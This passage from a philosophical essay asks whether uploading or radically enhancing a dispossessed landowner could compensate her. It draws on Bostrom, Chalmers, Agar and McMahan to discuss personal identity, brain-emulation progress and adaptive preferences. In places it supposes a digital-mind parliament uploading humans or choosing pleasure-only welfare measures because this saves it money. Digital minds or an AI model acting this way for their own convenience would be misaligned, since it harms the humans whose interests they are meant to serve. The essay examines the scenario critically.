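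The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's paper alarming. He objects that it ignores everyone who would never be born if humanity died out, and nearly everything that living people want apart from their own well-being. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find even 1% outrageous. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom does say that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. He also says that he is considering only the interests of existing people, but Häggström regards that statement as a way to avoid responsibility for the conclusions.

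Other critics have noticed a problem in one of the paper's footnotes, where Bostrom says that x could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. A launch that killed 97% of people and gave each survivor 1,400 years of life would then pass his simplest test without compensating the dead, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42.

Critics also say that ordinary medicine might extend life greatly without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify waiting longer, but he doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is. It would also change the landowner's baseline. If she could have expected to live for 200 years anyway, the government can't count those years as part of its payment.

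Most of these objections are to the gamble and are much weaker against the prize. If a safe treatment for ageing already existed, giving it to the landowner would put nobody else at risk. But Häggström's point about preferences would still apply to her. If she most wanted to pass the farm on to her children, adding up her own good years would leave that out.

### When the payment suits the payer

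A digital majority may prefer uploading because it could make humans cheaper to support. Suppose it costs $50,000 a year to keep the landowner comfortable in her body and $50 a year to keep her equally comfortable as an upload. Parliament could upload her, keep the farm and save almost the whole cost of supporting her. She would be right to be suspicious of an offer to upload her, since Parliament would gain so much if she accepted.

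Cheap uploads could also make it harder to stay human. Sotala describes the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that copying would lead to billions of digital minds living in the space of one skyscraper, "paying astronomical rents that would exclude most humans". A landowner who turned down uploading might no longer be able to afford to live near them.

However, uploads could remain expensive to run for a long time. The lowest estimate Sotala reports for an upload is 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, an upload running at human speed on H100 chips would draw at least 350 kilowatts, compared with the human body's 100 watts. Assuming the same 40% yearly improvement in chip efficiency as before, uploads would match the body's power use in about 24 years, or about 72 years on the highest estimate. Offering uploading early could therefore be very expensive for a government.

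Uploading could be a good benefit even if it were cheap, just as a course of antibiotics that costs a few dollars can save someone's life. A payment that leaves the landowner no worse off is adequate, however easy it is for the government to provide. But if uploading her saves money, the government can afford to give her both the upload and a large income. If it refuses, she has some reason to think that it chose uploading for its own convenience.

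The cheaper a great benefit is, the harder it is for the government to justify withholding it from anyone. But if everyone can choose to become posthuman, as in the lowest of Bostrom and Shulman's guarantees, that option doesn't compensate the landowner any more than an equal payment to all humans would, because her neighbour gets it too and still has his farm. The government could make uploading count as compensation by denying it to him, but it would be absurd to let him die of old age for that reason.

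## Whether an upload is the person who was owed

The sums about a longer or faster life assumed that the landowner would be the one living it. If she wouldn't be, the offer to upload her faces a short objection, the replacement argument:

1. Compensation has to reach the person who suffered the loss.
2. The upload is not the landowner.
3. So nothing the government gives the upload compensates the landowner.

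The first premise is hard to reject, since paying her sister wouldn't compensate her, however alike the two were. Most of the dispute is about the second premise, and whether it is true may depend on how engineers make the upload.

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes three methods. Destructive uploading would freeze the brain, cut it into thin layers, record the neurons and their connections, and load the result into a computer model. Nondestructive uploading would scan a living brain and leave it intact. Gradual uploading would attach a tiny machine to each neuron, which would learn to reproduce its behavior and then replace it, until nothing biological was left.

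### When the original is still there

Suppose a scanner records the landowner's brain overnight without harming her. In the morning, two women remember losing the farm. One wakes in a virtual farmhouse with $5 million a year and centuries to live. The other wakes in the motel where she fell asleep, with no farm and no money, and an official tells her the government has now paid her in full.

She would be right to object. Chalmers imagines being scanned this way, leaving both a BioDave and a DigiDave. He thinks it natural to say that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends because BioDave *is* Dave, while DigiDave has some rights but not those. A claim for a stolen farm is also a possession, so if the woman in the motel still owns her truck, she still owns her claim.

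One could reply that the landowner has split in two. Philosophers call this fission, and their usual example is a surgeon who puts the two halves of a brain into separate bodies. Calling both of the resulting people the original is awkward, because they would then have to be the same person as each other. Chalmers reports Derek Parfit's suggestion that the original stands in a special relation to both, and that this relation is what matters in survival, whether or not either of them is strictly the same person as the original. On this view the landowner survives as both women, but the official still has a problem because one of them has received nothing.

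The view that paying an upload compensates the original person is easier to defend if a person is something like a novel. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case one person could have many instances, just as a book has many copies. Paying any copy might then count as paying the person. But this would let a government settle an enormous debt to a woman by running one contented copy of her while she went hungry. Whatever a person is, compensation has to reach the particular individual who can go hungry.

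### Destroying the brain, at once or by degrees

If the government uses the destructive method, no original is left in the motel to object. Chalmers argues for pessimism here on the grounds that if the upload isn't the landowner while she is alive and well, it is hard to see why destroying her brain would turn it into her, and officials can't normally pay a debt by killing the person they owe.

Even if an upload works exactly as the brain of the person who was owed did, that doesn't make it the same person. Chalmers asks us to imagine a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead.

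Some philosophers answer that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, called her closest continuer. The woman in the motel is the closest continuer while she exists, and the upload is once she is gone. Chalmers notes that many people will dislike making survival depend on outside facts like this. On this view, whether the government had compensated the landowner would depend on whether a technician had destroyed her brain.

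Gradual replacement makes the opposite conclusion look just as natural. Suppose engineers replace 1% of her brain every month for 100 months with circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did, and the government pays her in instalments over the same period. The first instalment surely reaches her, since a 1% implant doesn't turn anyone into somebody else. If each later month is no different, the hundredth instalment reaches her too, although her whole brain is now digital. Anyone who denies this has to say in which month the government began paying a stranger. If the engineers replaced one neuron at a time, they would have to name the neuron whose replacement killed her, even though healthy people survive losing neurons all the time.

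They could say instead that survival comes in degrees, so the person who receives each instalment is a little less her than the one who received the last. Chalmers finds this hard to accept because our brains also replace their matter over the years, and by the same reasoning that process would be slowly killing us.

Chalmers then speeds the process up. If she survives a replacement that takes 100 months, she presumably survives one that takes an hour, a minute or a few seconds. At the limit, the engineers replace everything at once, which is destructive uploading. Chalmers admits that his two arguments can't both be sound. He thinks a pessimist should say that the intermediate stages preserve the person's identity, just as a ship stays the same ship if carpenters replace its planks one at a time, while a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. He is reasonably confident that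 people would survive gradual uploading. He is inclined to think they would survive destructive uploading too, but he would hesitate before trying it.

Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, think it is a mistake to prefer the slow method. The philosopher Susan Schneider, writing with Joseph Corabi, also thinks the two methods raise the same problems, but concludes that there is good reason to doubt both. One of her worries is that ordinary objects move through space along a continuous path, whereas an upload appears in a computer that the person's brain never entered. This is a serious worry about scanning, but it has less force if the new circuits sit inside the landowner's skull and she goes about her business throughout. A government that wanted to be sure of paying her should therefore still prefer the slow method.

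All of this assumes that the upload has experiences, since otherwise the government is paying nobody. Some philosophers hold that consciousness is essentially biological. Others, called functionalists, hold that it depends on how a system is organised, whatever the system is made of. Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue for functionalism. If consciousness disappeared during the replacement, it would have to either vanish when a single tiny component was replaced or fade bit by bit. If it faded, the landowner might lose all experience of colour while behaving as usual and sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both sudden loss and fading very hard to believe.

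Her insistence wouldn't be evidence by itself, because circuits that copy her neurons perfectly would make her say the same thing whether or not she was conscious. Chalmers relies on how bizarre it would be for a thinking person to be so wrong about her own experience. That is a reason to expect uploads to be conscious, but he accepts that it is logically possible they wouldn't be.

### What the theories imply about the debt

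The table shows what four views of survival imply if the upload is accurate and conscious.

| What survival requires | Original left alive | Brain destroyed at once | Neurons replaced gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological view: the same living brain or organism | Upload is someone else | Upload is someone else | Upload is probably someone else by the end |
| Psychological view: continuing memories and other mental states, with the right causes | Two equally good candidates | Upload is the landowner | Upload is the landowner |
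| Closest-continuer view: being the most closely related later being | Upload is someone else | Upload is the landowner | Upload is the landowner |
| Parfit's view: the right relation, with or without identity | Both have what matters | Upload has what matters | Upload has what matters |

Parfit's view challenges the first premise of the replacement argument rather than the second. If identity isn't what matters in survival, perhaps compensation needn't reach the same person, as long as it reaches someone who has everything the original person had reason to care about in surviving. This seems to be the best defence of a destructive upload as compensation, because it works even if the upload is, strictly speaking, a new individual. But the landowner would have to accept a controversial philosophical view before she could consider herself compensated.

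Bostrom and Shulman suggest, very tentatively and without defending it at length, that people can survive uploading, which they compare to regaining consciousness after a coma. The comparison answers the objection that a gap in consciousness ends a person's life, but not Schneider's objection, since a coma patient wakes up with the brain she had before. Gradual replacement is some evidence that people can survive a change of hardware, and comas are good evidence that they can survive an interruption, but the pessimists dispute that they can survive both at once.

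Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, offers a compromise based on the distinction between a type, such as a novel, and its tokens, the individual copies. Walker grants that uploading doesn't preserve the token, but thinks that someone may still have good reason to accept that loss to preserve the type. The landowner might well agree if she were dying anyway. But the argument concedes too much to defend the government, because the token that isn't preserved is the woman who lost the farm.

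### What philosophers think

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 1,000 professional philosophers answered a question on whether replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation is survival or death. 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that it is death and 27.5% the view that it is survival, while the rest gave other answers.

This is surprising at first, because the psychological view of identity was the most popular in the same survey, with 44% support against 19% for the biological view. Doubts about machine consciousness may explain some of the mismatch. Only a third of those who answered a separate question favoured functionalism about consciousness. Opinion was much more even on teletransportation, where a machine destroys someone and builds a duplicate out of new matter, with 40% considering it death and 35% survival. Unlike an upload, that duplicate is still flesh and blood.

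Even philosophers who hold the same theory of personal identity disagree about whether people survive teletransportation. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 version of the survey, 67% of those who held a psychological view thought people survive it, while 22% thought it was death. Among those who held a biological view, 12% said survival and 70% said death.

If the landowner deferred to the philosophers surveyed in 2020 and ignored those who chose neither side, she would give herself about a one-in-three chance of surviving the upload. She might reasonably distrust that number, because only 23% of the philosophers contacted completed the survey and nobody has a good way to check who is right. Still, a government can't tell her that experts think uploading is safe.

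People interested in preserving their brains seem less worried. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about their present selves. The survey's organiser found this baffling, since most people discount the future somewhat. The result suggests that an upload would give some people everything they want from survival, but such people are probably much more common among cryonics enthusiasts than in the general population.

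### How far brain emulation has come

An upload could also fail to be the landowner because it is a bad copy, and the science of copying brains is at an early stage. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match what a brain does, from an emulation, which has to do so by reproducing the brain's internal workings. According to the same report, no one has yet recorded the activity of a whole brain, neuron by neuron, in any animal.

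The most advanced work is on fruit flies. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly and released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how much the underlying data leave out. Researchers have mapped all 139,255 neurons of an adult female fly's brain and about 50 million connections between them. The map doesn't show how strong the signal is at each connection or how learning changes it. A 2024 model based on the map therefore gave every neuron the same firing threshold, because nobody could measure each one. The model still predicted some, but not all, of what real flies did when researchers switched on particular neurons.

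A map of the male fly's nervous system led to more demonstrations, including a fly that played the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026) then wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The game-playing fly had been trained so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw.

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. A 2023 report estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* says it might now take about five years and $100 million. Its author expects a human emulation within the next few decades, but not the next few years.

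The missing details are the ones that matter most for the landowner. An emulated fly with average thresholds everywhere may still stick out its proboscis for sugar, but an emulated woman with average thresholds everywhere might be someone who had never farmed. Gizmodo's *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead* reports that the 312 neuroscientists surveyed largely agreed that memories have a physical basis, but not on what it is. Until neuroscientists know, engineers can't be sure that a scan has captured what the landowner learned about her soil in thirty years.

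### A payment that may kill the claimant

Suppose the copying is perfect and only the philosophy is in doubt. Parliament accepts that it owes the landowner the equivalent of 40 good years of life. It offers to upload her destructively and run the upload for 1,000 years. She is more optimistic than the philosophers and thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving. Her expected gain looks like

0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500 years

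which is over twelve times the debt. But if the pessimists are right, she is dead and unpaid, and someone else gets the thousand years.

The calculation also leaves out the 40 years she could have lived in her own body. The offer has to cover these as well as the debt, so it must be worth at least 80 years. It easily meets this threshold, which requires a credence of only 8%. Even with the diminishing returns that Bostrom assumed in his calculations about superintelligence, the gamble is worth about 390 certain years.

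As in those calculations, discounting makes far more difference. At 3% a year, 1,000 years are worth about 33 years today, and a 50% chance of them is worth about 17. The 40 years she already has are worth 23. She would be worse off accepting, even before anyone paid her for the farm. She would need a credence of about 70% to break even.

It's doubtful that a gamble is compensation, even when the odds favour her. If the government owed her $1 million and offered her instead a lottery ticket with an even chance of $25 million, she might gladly take it. That swap would settle the debt even if the ticket lost, because she could have refused it. But if the government forced the ticket on her and it lost, it would still owe her $1 million, even though the ticket had been worth $12.5 million on average.

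Uploading is also worse than a lottery because the risk is shared. If a million people each buy a ticket with an even chance of winning, about half of them win. But if they all upload by the same method, then on most theories they all survive or all die, because the uncertainty is about what counts as survival, not about luck. A parliament that uploaded a million claimants at those odds would be taking an even chance of killing all of them, rather than compensating about half.

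Nobody would find out if uploading had killed the landowner, because the upload would remember signing the form, feel fine and thank the officials either way. Unlike the losers of a lottery, a dead landowner could not complain.

The offer looks better if survival comes in degrees. Her 50% might then mean that she would certainly half survive, rather than that she had an even chance of dying. Half surviving for 1,000 years might be worth as much as fully surviving for 500, with no outcome in which she got nothing. But it isn't clear what half surviving would be like or how officials could measure it, so it would be a strange thing to rely on when paying a debt.

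A much simpler way to reduce the risk is for the government to first give her things that certainly reach her, such as money and medical care, and offer the upload when she is close to a natural death. She would then risk a few weeks of life for a chance at 1,000 years. She could also ask for gradual replacement if engineers can do it by then. The government would need a good reason to insist on uploading her now.

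### Whether the upload is an heir

A debt survives the creditor's death. If the government owes the landowner $200 million and she dies, it owes the money to her estate. So the government may not need to decide whether her upload is the same person. The upload is either the claimant or her successor, and paying it would be right in both cases.

For money, this works if she has named the upload in her will. If she hasn't, the government still has to decide whether the upload is the person it owed. Suppose she has a daughter who would inherit everything. If the landowner survives as the upload, the daughter has to wait. If she doesn't, the $200 million belongs to the daughter now, and the government has given it to the wrong person. Sotala suggests that the law might count uploads as the same people they were before. Officials would then know where to send the money, but the daughter still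 wouldn't know whether her mother was dead.

Years of life are different, because an heir can't collect them on someone else's behalf. If the government owes a patient a kidney operation and he dies waiting, it can't make up for that by operating on his son. Also, in ordinary cases the debtor doesn't cause the creditor's death. If a government killed its creditors and then paid their children, it would have settled its debts but would still have committed murder.

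Even so, an upload would be a better successor than most. It would know which of the landowner's fields floods in March and would want to finish what she had started, which her daughter might not. Bostrom and Shulman think there is a "colorable claim" that the dead can benefit from having more or less accurate replicas made of them. If so, paying the upload benefits the landowner, much as publishing a dead novelist's last book benefits him. That benefit would still be a poor substitute for the decades she might have lived.

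### Copies and the human share

Whether an upload counts as the original person also affects everyone else who depends on the human share. Suppose the law treats the landowner's upload as the landowner, so she keeps her $5 million a year. She then makes 1,000 copies of herself. If all 1,001 could claim the full payment because they remember the farm, the government would owe about $5 billion a year for one farm. If one human in a thousand uploaded and made 1,000 copies, the number of claimants on the human share would double.

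The government can fairly answer that it caused only one loss and that she made the copies herself. If all 1,001 of them split the payment, each gets just under $5,000 a year, which is about the level at which a human life was neutral in the earlier example. An upload might eventually live well on much less, though.

Votes raise the same problem. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates herself might have to share her voting power with the copies, which would leave each of these women with 1/1,001 of a vote. They think we would want a rule like this if ordinary humans could duplicate themselves. They also suggest that copies from illegal mass replication might face limits on their political power, partly so that nobody has a reason to make them.

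How harsh this is depends on whether a copy is a new person or another instance of the old one, which Shulman and Bostrom say may be unclear even when the copy is exact. If the copies are all the landowner, giving them one vote between them follows the principle of one person, one vote. If they are new people, the rule punishes them for something she did, as if a mother's children had to share her vote. One of them might spend thirty years as a teacher and come to disagree with the others about everything, and she would still have a thousandth of her neighbour's voting power.

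But children take eighteen years to become voters, and their mother can't count on how they will vote. A copy made on the morning of an election would vote exactly as the original did. It might be fairer to start each copy with a fraction of a vote and increase it as she develops a life and opinions of her own. The waiting period would have to be measured in calendar time, because a copy running a thousand times as fast as a human would live through eighteen years in less than a week. The law would also have to limit the number of copies, or a candidate could make them years before an election and wait for them to gain votes.

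### A mind built to match

If a company designed from scratch a mind that matched the landowner's upload in every detail, including vivid memories of ploughing, the two would have the same moral status under the non-discrimination principles. It would be just as wrong to torture or delete one as the other.

An upload and a designed mind with the same memories wouldn't have the same claim to compensation, even if they had equal moral status. A landowner and her neighbour have equal moral status, but if the government takes only her farm, it owes compensation only to her. The upload's memories of ploughing come from the landowner who did it, whereas the designed mind's come from the company that designed it. The psychological view counts memories towards survival only if they have the right causes, so it can treat the upload as the claimant and the designed mind as sincerely mistaken. On the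 biological view, neither mind is the claimant, and the upload can inherit only what the landowner left it.

An upload's claim to the human share is harder to defend, because it depends largely on why humans have that share. If digital minds promised it to existing humans in exchange for power, an upload who is one of those humans can hold them to the promise, which the designed mind can't do. If humans get it because bodies are expensive to feed and house, an upload has no better claim than any other software. If they get it because of their ties to other humans, the upload may have a claim through her husband and old friends. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds who work as our assistants and administrators can also become part of our social lives, and we may be closer to them than to humans on the other side of the world. Having been human therefore supports an upload's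 claim only if it comes with some promise, debt or relationship that the designed mind lacks.

Some minds would fall between the two. Chalmers discusses uploads that a superintelligent AI might reconstruct from brain scans, videos, writings and the testimony of friends. Such a mind's memories would trace back to the original person, but indirectly and with a good deal of guesswork. If resemblance were enough to inherit a claim, a company could build replicas of dead landowners from their home videos and seek compensation from the government. Requiring a will would prevent most such claims and let the landowner decide whether an upload should get her money.

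## Whether a radically enhanced person has been compensated

Suppose the landowner turns down uploading and instead has her mind radically enhanced in her own body. The procedure doesn't destroy her brain or create a copy of her, so it is easier to believe that the person who lost the farm is the one being compensated. But enhancement may change what she cares about. If she no longer wants the farm, the government may have made up for her loss, or it may have replaced her with someone who doesn't mind it.

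Agar, who supports moderate enhancement and opposes radical enhancement, thinks this is a serious danger. In *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job*, Agar and McDonald (2017) call a change transformative if it greatly alters how much a person values her experiences or achievements. Their clearest examples come from science fiction, but they think nearly everyone has a compelling reason to reject too much enhancement, because people could lose their relationships with others.

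### What she could lose

Agar doesn't claim that enhanced people would have bad lives. Davies's *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* describes one of Agar's examples, *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace humans with emotionless "pod people" who are satisfied with their lives and glad to be rid of their emotions. Agar thinks it would be a mistake for a human to become one, even if she knew she would be glad afterwards. In his *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), he similarly says that there is nothing objectively inferior about being a chimpanzee, but that his own values make it wrong for him to become one.

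Agar's argument about identity starts from memory. As John Danaher explains in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, brains keep outlines of the past and rebuild the details from what a person knows and cares about now. Ronald Reagan reportedly forgot in his last years that he had been president, and Agar speculates that he had mostly lost the background knowledge he needed to rebuild those memories. A radically enhanced landowner could look up everything she ever did on the farm, but thirty years of improving her soil might seem as trivial to her as tying a shoelace does now, and she might never bother to remember them.

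Danaher stresses that Agar says only that enhancement *could* undermine identity. Agar can rely on what he calls an evaluative sense of identity, which concerns what makes a person's continued existence worth having, so he doesn't have to show that the landowner would literally become someone else. She could survive as the same person in the strict sense and still lose nearly everything she wanted to survive for.

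The threat to relationships is the most persuasive part of Davies's case, because people don't usually replace a husband or a friend with someone who has better qualities. He describes two ways enhancement could end a marriage. If only the landowner has the treatment, the things she and her husband enjoy together may become too simple for her, and she may come to feel about him as an adult feels about a child. If they both have it, their new interests may draw them apart. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, adds that humans and posthumans might stop feeling spontaneous empathy for each other, which could lead to hostility and a breakdown in cooperation. That would be especially dangerous for humans if digital minds already outnumbered them.

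Davies thinks Agar is too pessimistic. A couple who love Bach might move on to music nobody can now imagine and still love music together. Very intelligent people enjoy simple things too, so an enhanced wife and an unenhanced husband could still share food, travel, sport and sex. Some marriages remain valuable even after one partner develops dementia. But Davies concedes that couples would prevent the dementia if they could, and that radical enhancement might open a wider gap than any couple has faced. The landowner should therefore treat the loss of her marriage as a serious risk, though not a certainty, and the government has to count that risk against the compensation.

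Extending someone's life without changing their mind is much less of a problem. Agar says that his argument about identity gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension. He has worried, though, that people with centuries to lose would become too frightened of accidents to live normally. Suppose a drive to the cinema carries a one-in-ten-million chance of death. For someone with 40 years left, the average loss is about two minutes of life. For someone with 1,400 years left, it is about 74 minutes, which is a lot to lose for a film. Davies replies that hardly anyone thinks about risk this way. People know that a cinema roof could fall on them and go anyway, and a longer life wouldn't make the roof any more likely to fall.

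### How much she has reason to care about her enhanced future

Even if the enhanced woman is the landowner, the landowner may have little reason now to care how well that woman's life goes. The philosopher Jeff McMahan calls the strength of a being's present interest in its own future its "time-relative interest". This depends on how much good the future holds and how closely the being's present psychology is connected to its future psychology. *Stacking time relative interests* (2019) gives the simplest case, an early embryo, which has no psychology and therefore no time-relative interest in the life ahead of it, however good that life would be. A newborn has a slight time-relative interest in its future.

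McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, explains what follows if we ignore these connections and assume that the strength of a being's interest in a future depends only on how good that future is. A conscious fetus would then have an extremely strong interest in staying alive, since it stands to gain a whole human life, and late abortion would be very hard to defend. McMahan thinks a fetus's present interests are in fact weak. If he is right, the landowner could have little reason to want a magnificent life that someone offers her.

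The simplest way to combine the two factors is to multiply them. Suppose an enhanced life would be five times as good as her life on the farm, but she would keep a tenth of her psychological connections. Her present interest in the enhanced life is then half as strong as her interest in her old one. She would need to keep a fifth of the connections for the two interests to be equal.

One objection is that a weak psychological connection can't be enough to stop compensation from reaching a claimant. Courts sometimes award money to a baby injured at birth, for her to collect when she grows up. The baby has very little psychological connection with the adult she becomes, yet nobody thinks the money goes to the wrong person.

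McMahan's distinction between killing a fetus and injuring it suggests an answer. Killing it frustrates only its own weak interests, but injuring it can also frustrate the strong interests of the adult it becomes. An adult who collects compensation for an injury suffered as a baby still has the injury. The enhanced landowner would have no comparable injury from losing the farm, because she wouldn't want it. Before the enhancement she does want the farm, but on McMahan's view she has only a weak interest in the payment at that point.

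### Growing up, and changes a person embraces

As Bostrom argued, growing up also changes what people value, and nobody thinks growing up is bad for a child. Agar agrees that a child would be unwise to take a "Peter Pan" pill and stay a child for ever. But he thinks adults have an authority over their lives that children lack, because adults can reason well enough to make lasting plans. Responsible parents stop an eight-year-old from joining the army because they expect the child to know better as an adult. Most children also want to grow up. An adult who doesn't expect radical enhancement has no similar reason to defer to a future enhanced self who might find her marriage or her love of Jane Austen worthless.

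In his letter to Danaher, Agar says that adults who *do* expect radical enhancement should judge their present choices by what their enhanced selves will know. Awkwardly, a government could then weaken the landowner's objections by telling her that her enhancement was inevitable. A better view is that she should judge her choices this way only if she wants to become that enhanced person, as most children want to become adults.

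The philosopher David DeGrazia examines five traits that people sometimes treat as too important to alter. He concludes that a person may change any of them, provided she chooses autonomously and identifies with the change. If the landowner has always longed to understand mathematics and thinks the farm kept her from it, enhancement may fulfil her aims better than the farm did.

But it is hard for people to identify with a change they can't imagine. L. A. Paul, another philosopher, calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it, and also changes the standards by which they judge it. Having a child is one example. Blackford points out that people make such choices all the time, partly because they already value some openness to change, even in their own values. They can also observe parents, doctors and soldiers before deciding to join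 them. Nobody has yet been radically enhanced, so Blackford compares radical enhancement to a young American's trip to Europe to "find herself", but with a high level of risk.

This problem would shrink once other people had been enhanced. An enhanced neighbour could tell the landowner whether he still loved his wife, which would be very useful to her. He could also tell her that he was glad to have been enhanced, but she would learn much less from that, because he would be judging by his new values.

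### Whether small steps help

Some transhumanists accept most of Agar's worries and try to address them by enhancing people gradually. Under "weak transhumanism", a proposal from 2023, society would raise human abilities in small steps, roughly one per generation. People would receive some of the improvements before birth or in early childhood, when they had few values to lose, and no one would rise far above her own starting level. After enough generations, people would have minds we would call radically enhanced, although none of them would have gone through a radical change.

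Spreading enhancement over generations would protect everyone's identity, but it can't compensate the landowner. She would get one moderate enhancement, and the radically enhanced people would be her distant descendants, who never owned the farm. Weak transhumanists would make an exception for people who had fallen far behind an enhanced society and wanted to catch up. They admit that this might end the person's old identity and compare it to voluntary euthanasia.

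The government could instead fit all the small steps into the landowner's own lifetime. Suppose each step preserves 95% of the psychological connections that remain. After 20 steps she has 36% of the original connections, and after 60 she has less than 5%. Gradual uploading doesn't have this problem because it can leave her memories and values as they were, whereas these steps change her values, among other things.

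Davies separates how suddenly a change happens from how large it is. He imagines a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. They slowly drift apart, and eventually they stay married only to please voters. They don't regret it, and they look back on their early love as naïve. But if they had foreseen this at the beginning, they would have had strong reasons to prevent it. Agar makes the same point about dementia, which may be less frightening if it comes on slowly but which everyone would still want to avoid.

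Small steps give people chances to influence the result. Davies suggests that partners who change gradually can affect how each other develops, and Blackford wants a pause to take stock after each moderate enhancement. But a landowner who takes stock after the fortieth step does so with values that the earlier steps have altered, and she may approve of a forty-first that the original landowner would have hated. The pauses protect the original landowner only if someone compares the result with what she cared about at the start, for example by checking that she still enjoys her husband's company. If she stops the enhancements when she no longer enjoys it, she may end up with only a moderate enhancement.

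She also has to stop enhancing herself at some point if she is to have a settled life. Agar fears that if every improvement is a reason for another, enhanced people will never reach a stage like adulthood, when their values stay fairly stable. Davies compares enhancement to walking along an endless beach that gets slightly better the further one goes. Some groups sit down at the entrance and others might walk for ever, but most could pick a good spot and stay there, even with a better one just ahead. That is a sensible reply, provided that the enhancements don't also remove her wish to stop.

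### Job's second family

Agar and McDonald use the biblical story of Job to illustrate what enhancement might do to relationships. Job is a rich and blameless man whom God allows Satan to test. He loses his animals and all ten of his children. God later gives him twice as many animals as before and ten new children, and the narrator says that no women in the land were as beautiful as Job's new daughters.

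If someone had asked Job beforehand to exchange his children for ten better ones, he would have refused, like any loving father. If someone offered years later to undo the exchange, so that the first ten children lived and the second ten never existed, he would refuse again, because by then he would love the second ten. He has no such conflict over his sheep, since he would gladly have swapped 7,000 for 14,000 and wouldn't later want to swap them back.

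Job would give the same answer about the sheep, then, whether we asked him before or after the exchange. His answer about the children would depend on when we asked, even though nobody has tampered with his mind. His refusal to undo the exchange shows that he loves his new children, not that they made up for the deaths of the others.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls this kind of mistake "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. A teenage girl may correctly predict that if she has a baby now, she will love the child and be glad she didn't wait, but it doesn't follow that she should have the baby now. She would be glad because of her attachment to that particular child, and her gladness would be reasonable even if waiting would have been better. Similarly, an enhanced landowner who had left her husband for an enhanced physicist might reasonably refuse to go back, but this wouldn't prove that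 enhancement was a good exchange for her first marriage.

### The same payment by two sets of values

Suppose that, by the values the landowner has when she loses the farm, her life there scores 100 and her life without it scores 60. She then accepts radical enhancement as compensation. Because she loses most of her friends and her interest in growing things, her enhanced life scores only 50 by those same values, so the enhancement has added to her loss.

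Her new life scores 500 and her life on the farm would score 20 by the values she has after the enhancement. She tells the officials that they have been extraordinarily generous, and they close her case.

The officials could instead give her a cheap injection whose only effect is to make her content. She would learn nothing and spend her days on a bench outside the motel, a life that scores 40 by her old values. But she would still say afterwards that her life scores 500, and she would still thank the officials. If they consider only what she says at the end, they have no reason to buy the expensive enhancement or pay her the $5 million a year.

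The contented woman would probably give 500 to any life, even one in a prison cell, while the enhanced woman can still tell good lives from bad ones. The officials could therefore ignore a favourable verdict from anyone who would have approved of any life, which would rule out the crude injection. But a more precise drug could make a woman adore the bench and find farms tedious. She would then compare lives carefully and still always favour what the government had given her.

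The table also includes a long, healthy life that leaves her values unchanged, with an assumed score of 150. A payment passes under a set of values if, by those values, the resulting life ranks at least as high as life on the farm.

| What she gets | Score by old values (farm = 100) | Score by later values | Passes by old values | Passes by later values | Passes by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
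| Nothing | 60 | 60 | No | No | No |
| Radical enhancement | 50 | 500 | No | Yes | No |
| Contentment injection | 40 | 500 | No | Yes | No |
| A much longer healthy life | 150 | 150 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first and last rows her values stay the same, so she has no conflict to resolve. In the middle rows she faces Paul's question, which Blackford quotes: "Which set of preferences should you be most concerned with?"

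### The case for her later values

The best defence of using the later values is that the landowner will have to live the later life. *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change* (Hawkins 2019) argues that a choice is good for someone if it leads to the future with the most well-being for her, whatever she wants now or wanted in the past. Its example is Sharon, a talented painter with recurrent severe depression who has come to see the illness as something she must endure for her gift. A medication would end the depressions but alter her personality, and she would give up her artistic career. She doesn't want it, but if she took it, she would find equally fulfilling work, accomplish more in it, form lasting relationships and think she had made an excellent choice.

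Most people will probably agree with Hawkins that the medication would be good for Sharon. The example is powerful because her present values seem to be getting in her way. The landowner might be similar if she clings to hard, lonely work because she can't imagine anything else.

The enhanced woman has also lived both lives, while the farmer has lived only one. John Stuart Mill thought that people who know two pleasures are the best judges of which is better. But if Agar is right about memory, the enhanced woman may no longer remember what was good about the farm. And few of us would trust a pod person to judge the value of emotions, even though it was once human.

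The worst result of this test is that it counts the contentment injection as full compensation. Hawkins recognises that her view, unless qualified, counts too many radical changes as good. Officials who measured only pleasure would accept the injection. Hawkins's approach is compatible with their theory, but also with theories that count knowledge, achievement and friendship. On those theories, the woman on the bench is wrong about how well she is doing. A digital parliament that wanted to save money would have an obvious reason to measure only pleasure.

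Philosophers and economists have worried about similar cases for decades. They call them adaptive preferences, which people form to fit what they can get. Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen has argued that very deprived people often learn to be satisfied with little, so their contentment is a poor measure of how they are doing. Elster distinguishes such adaptation from learning, as when someone tries two ways of life and finds she prefers the second.

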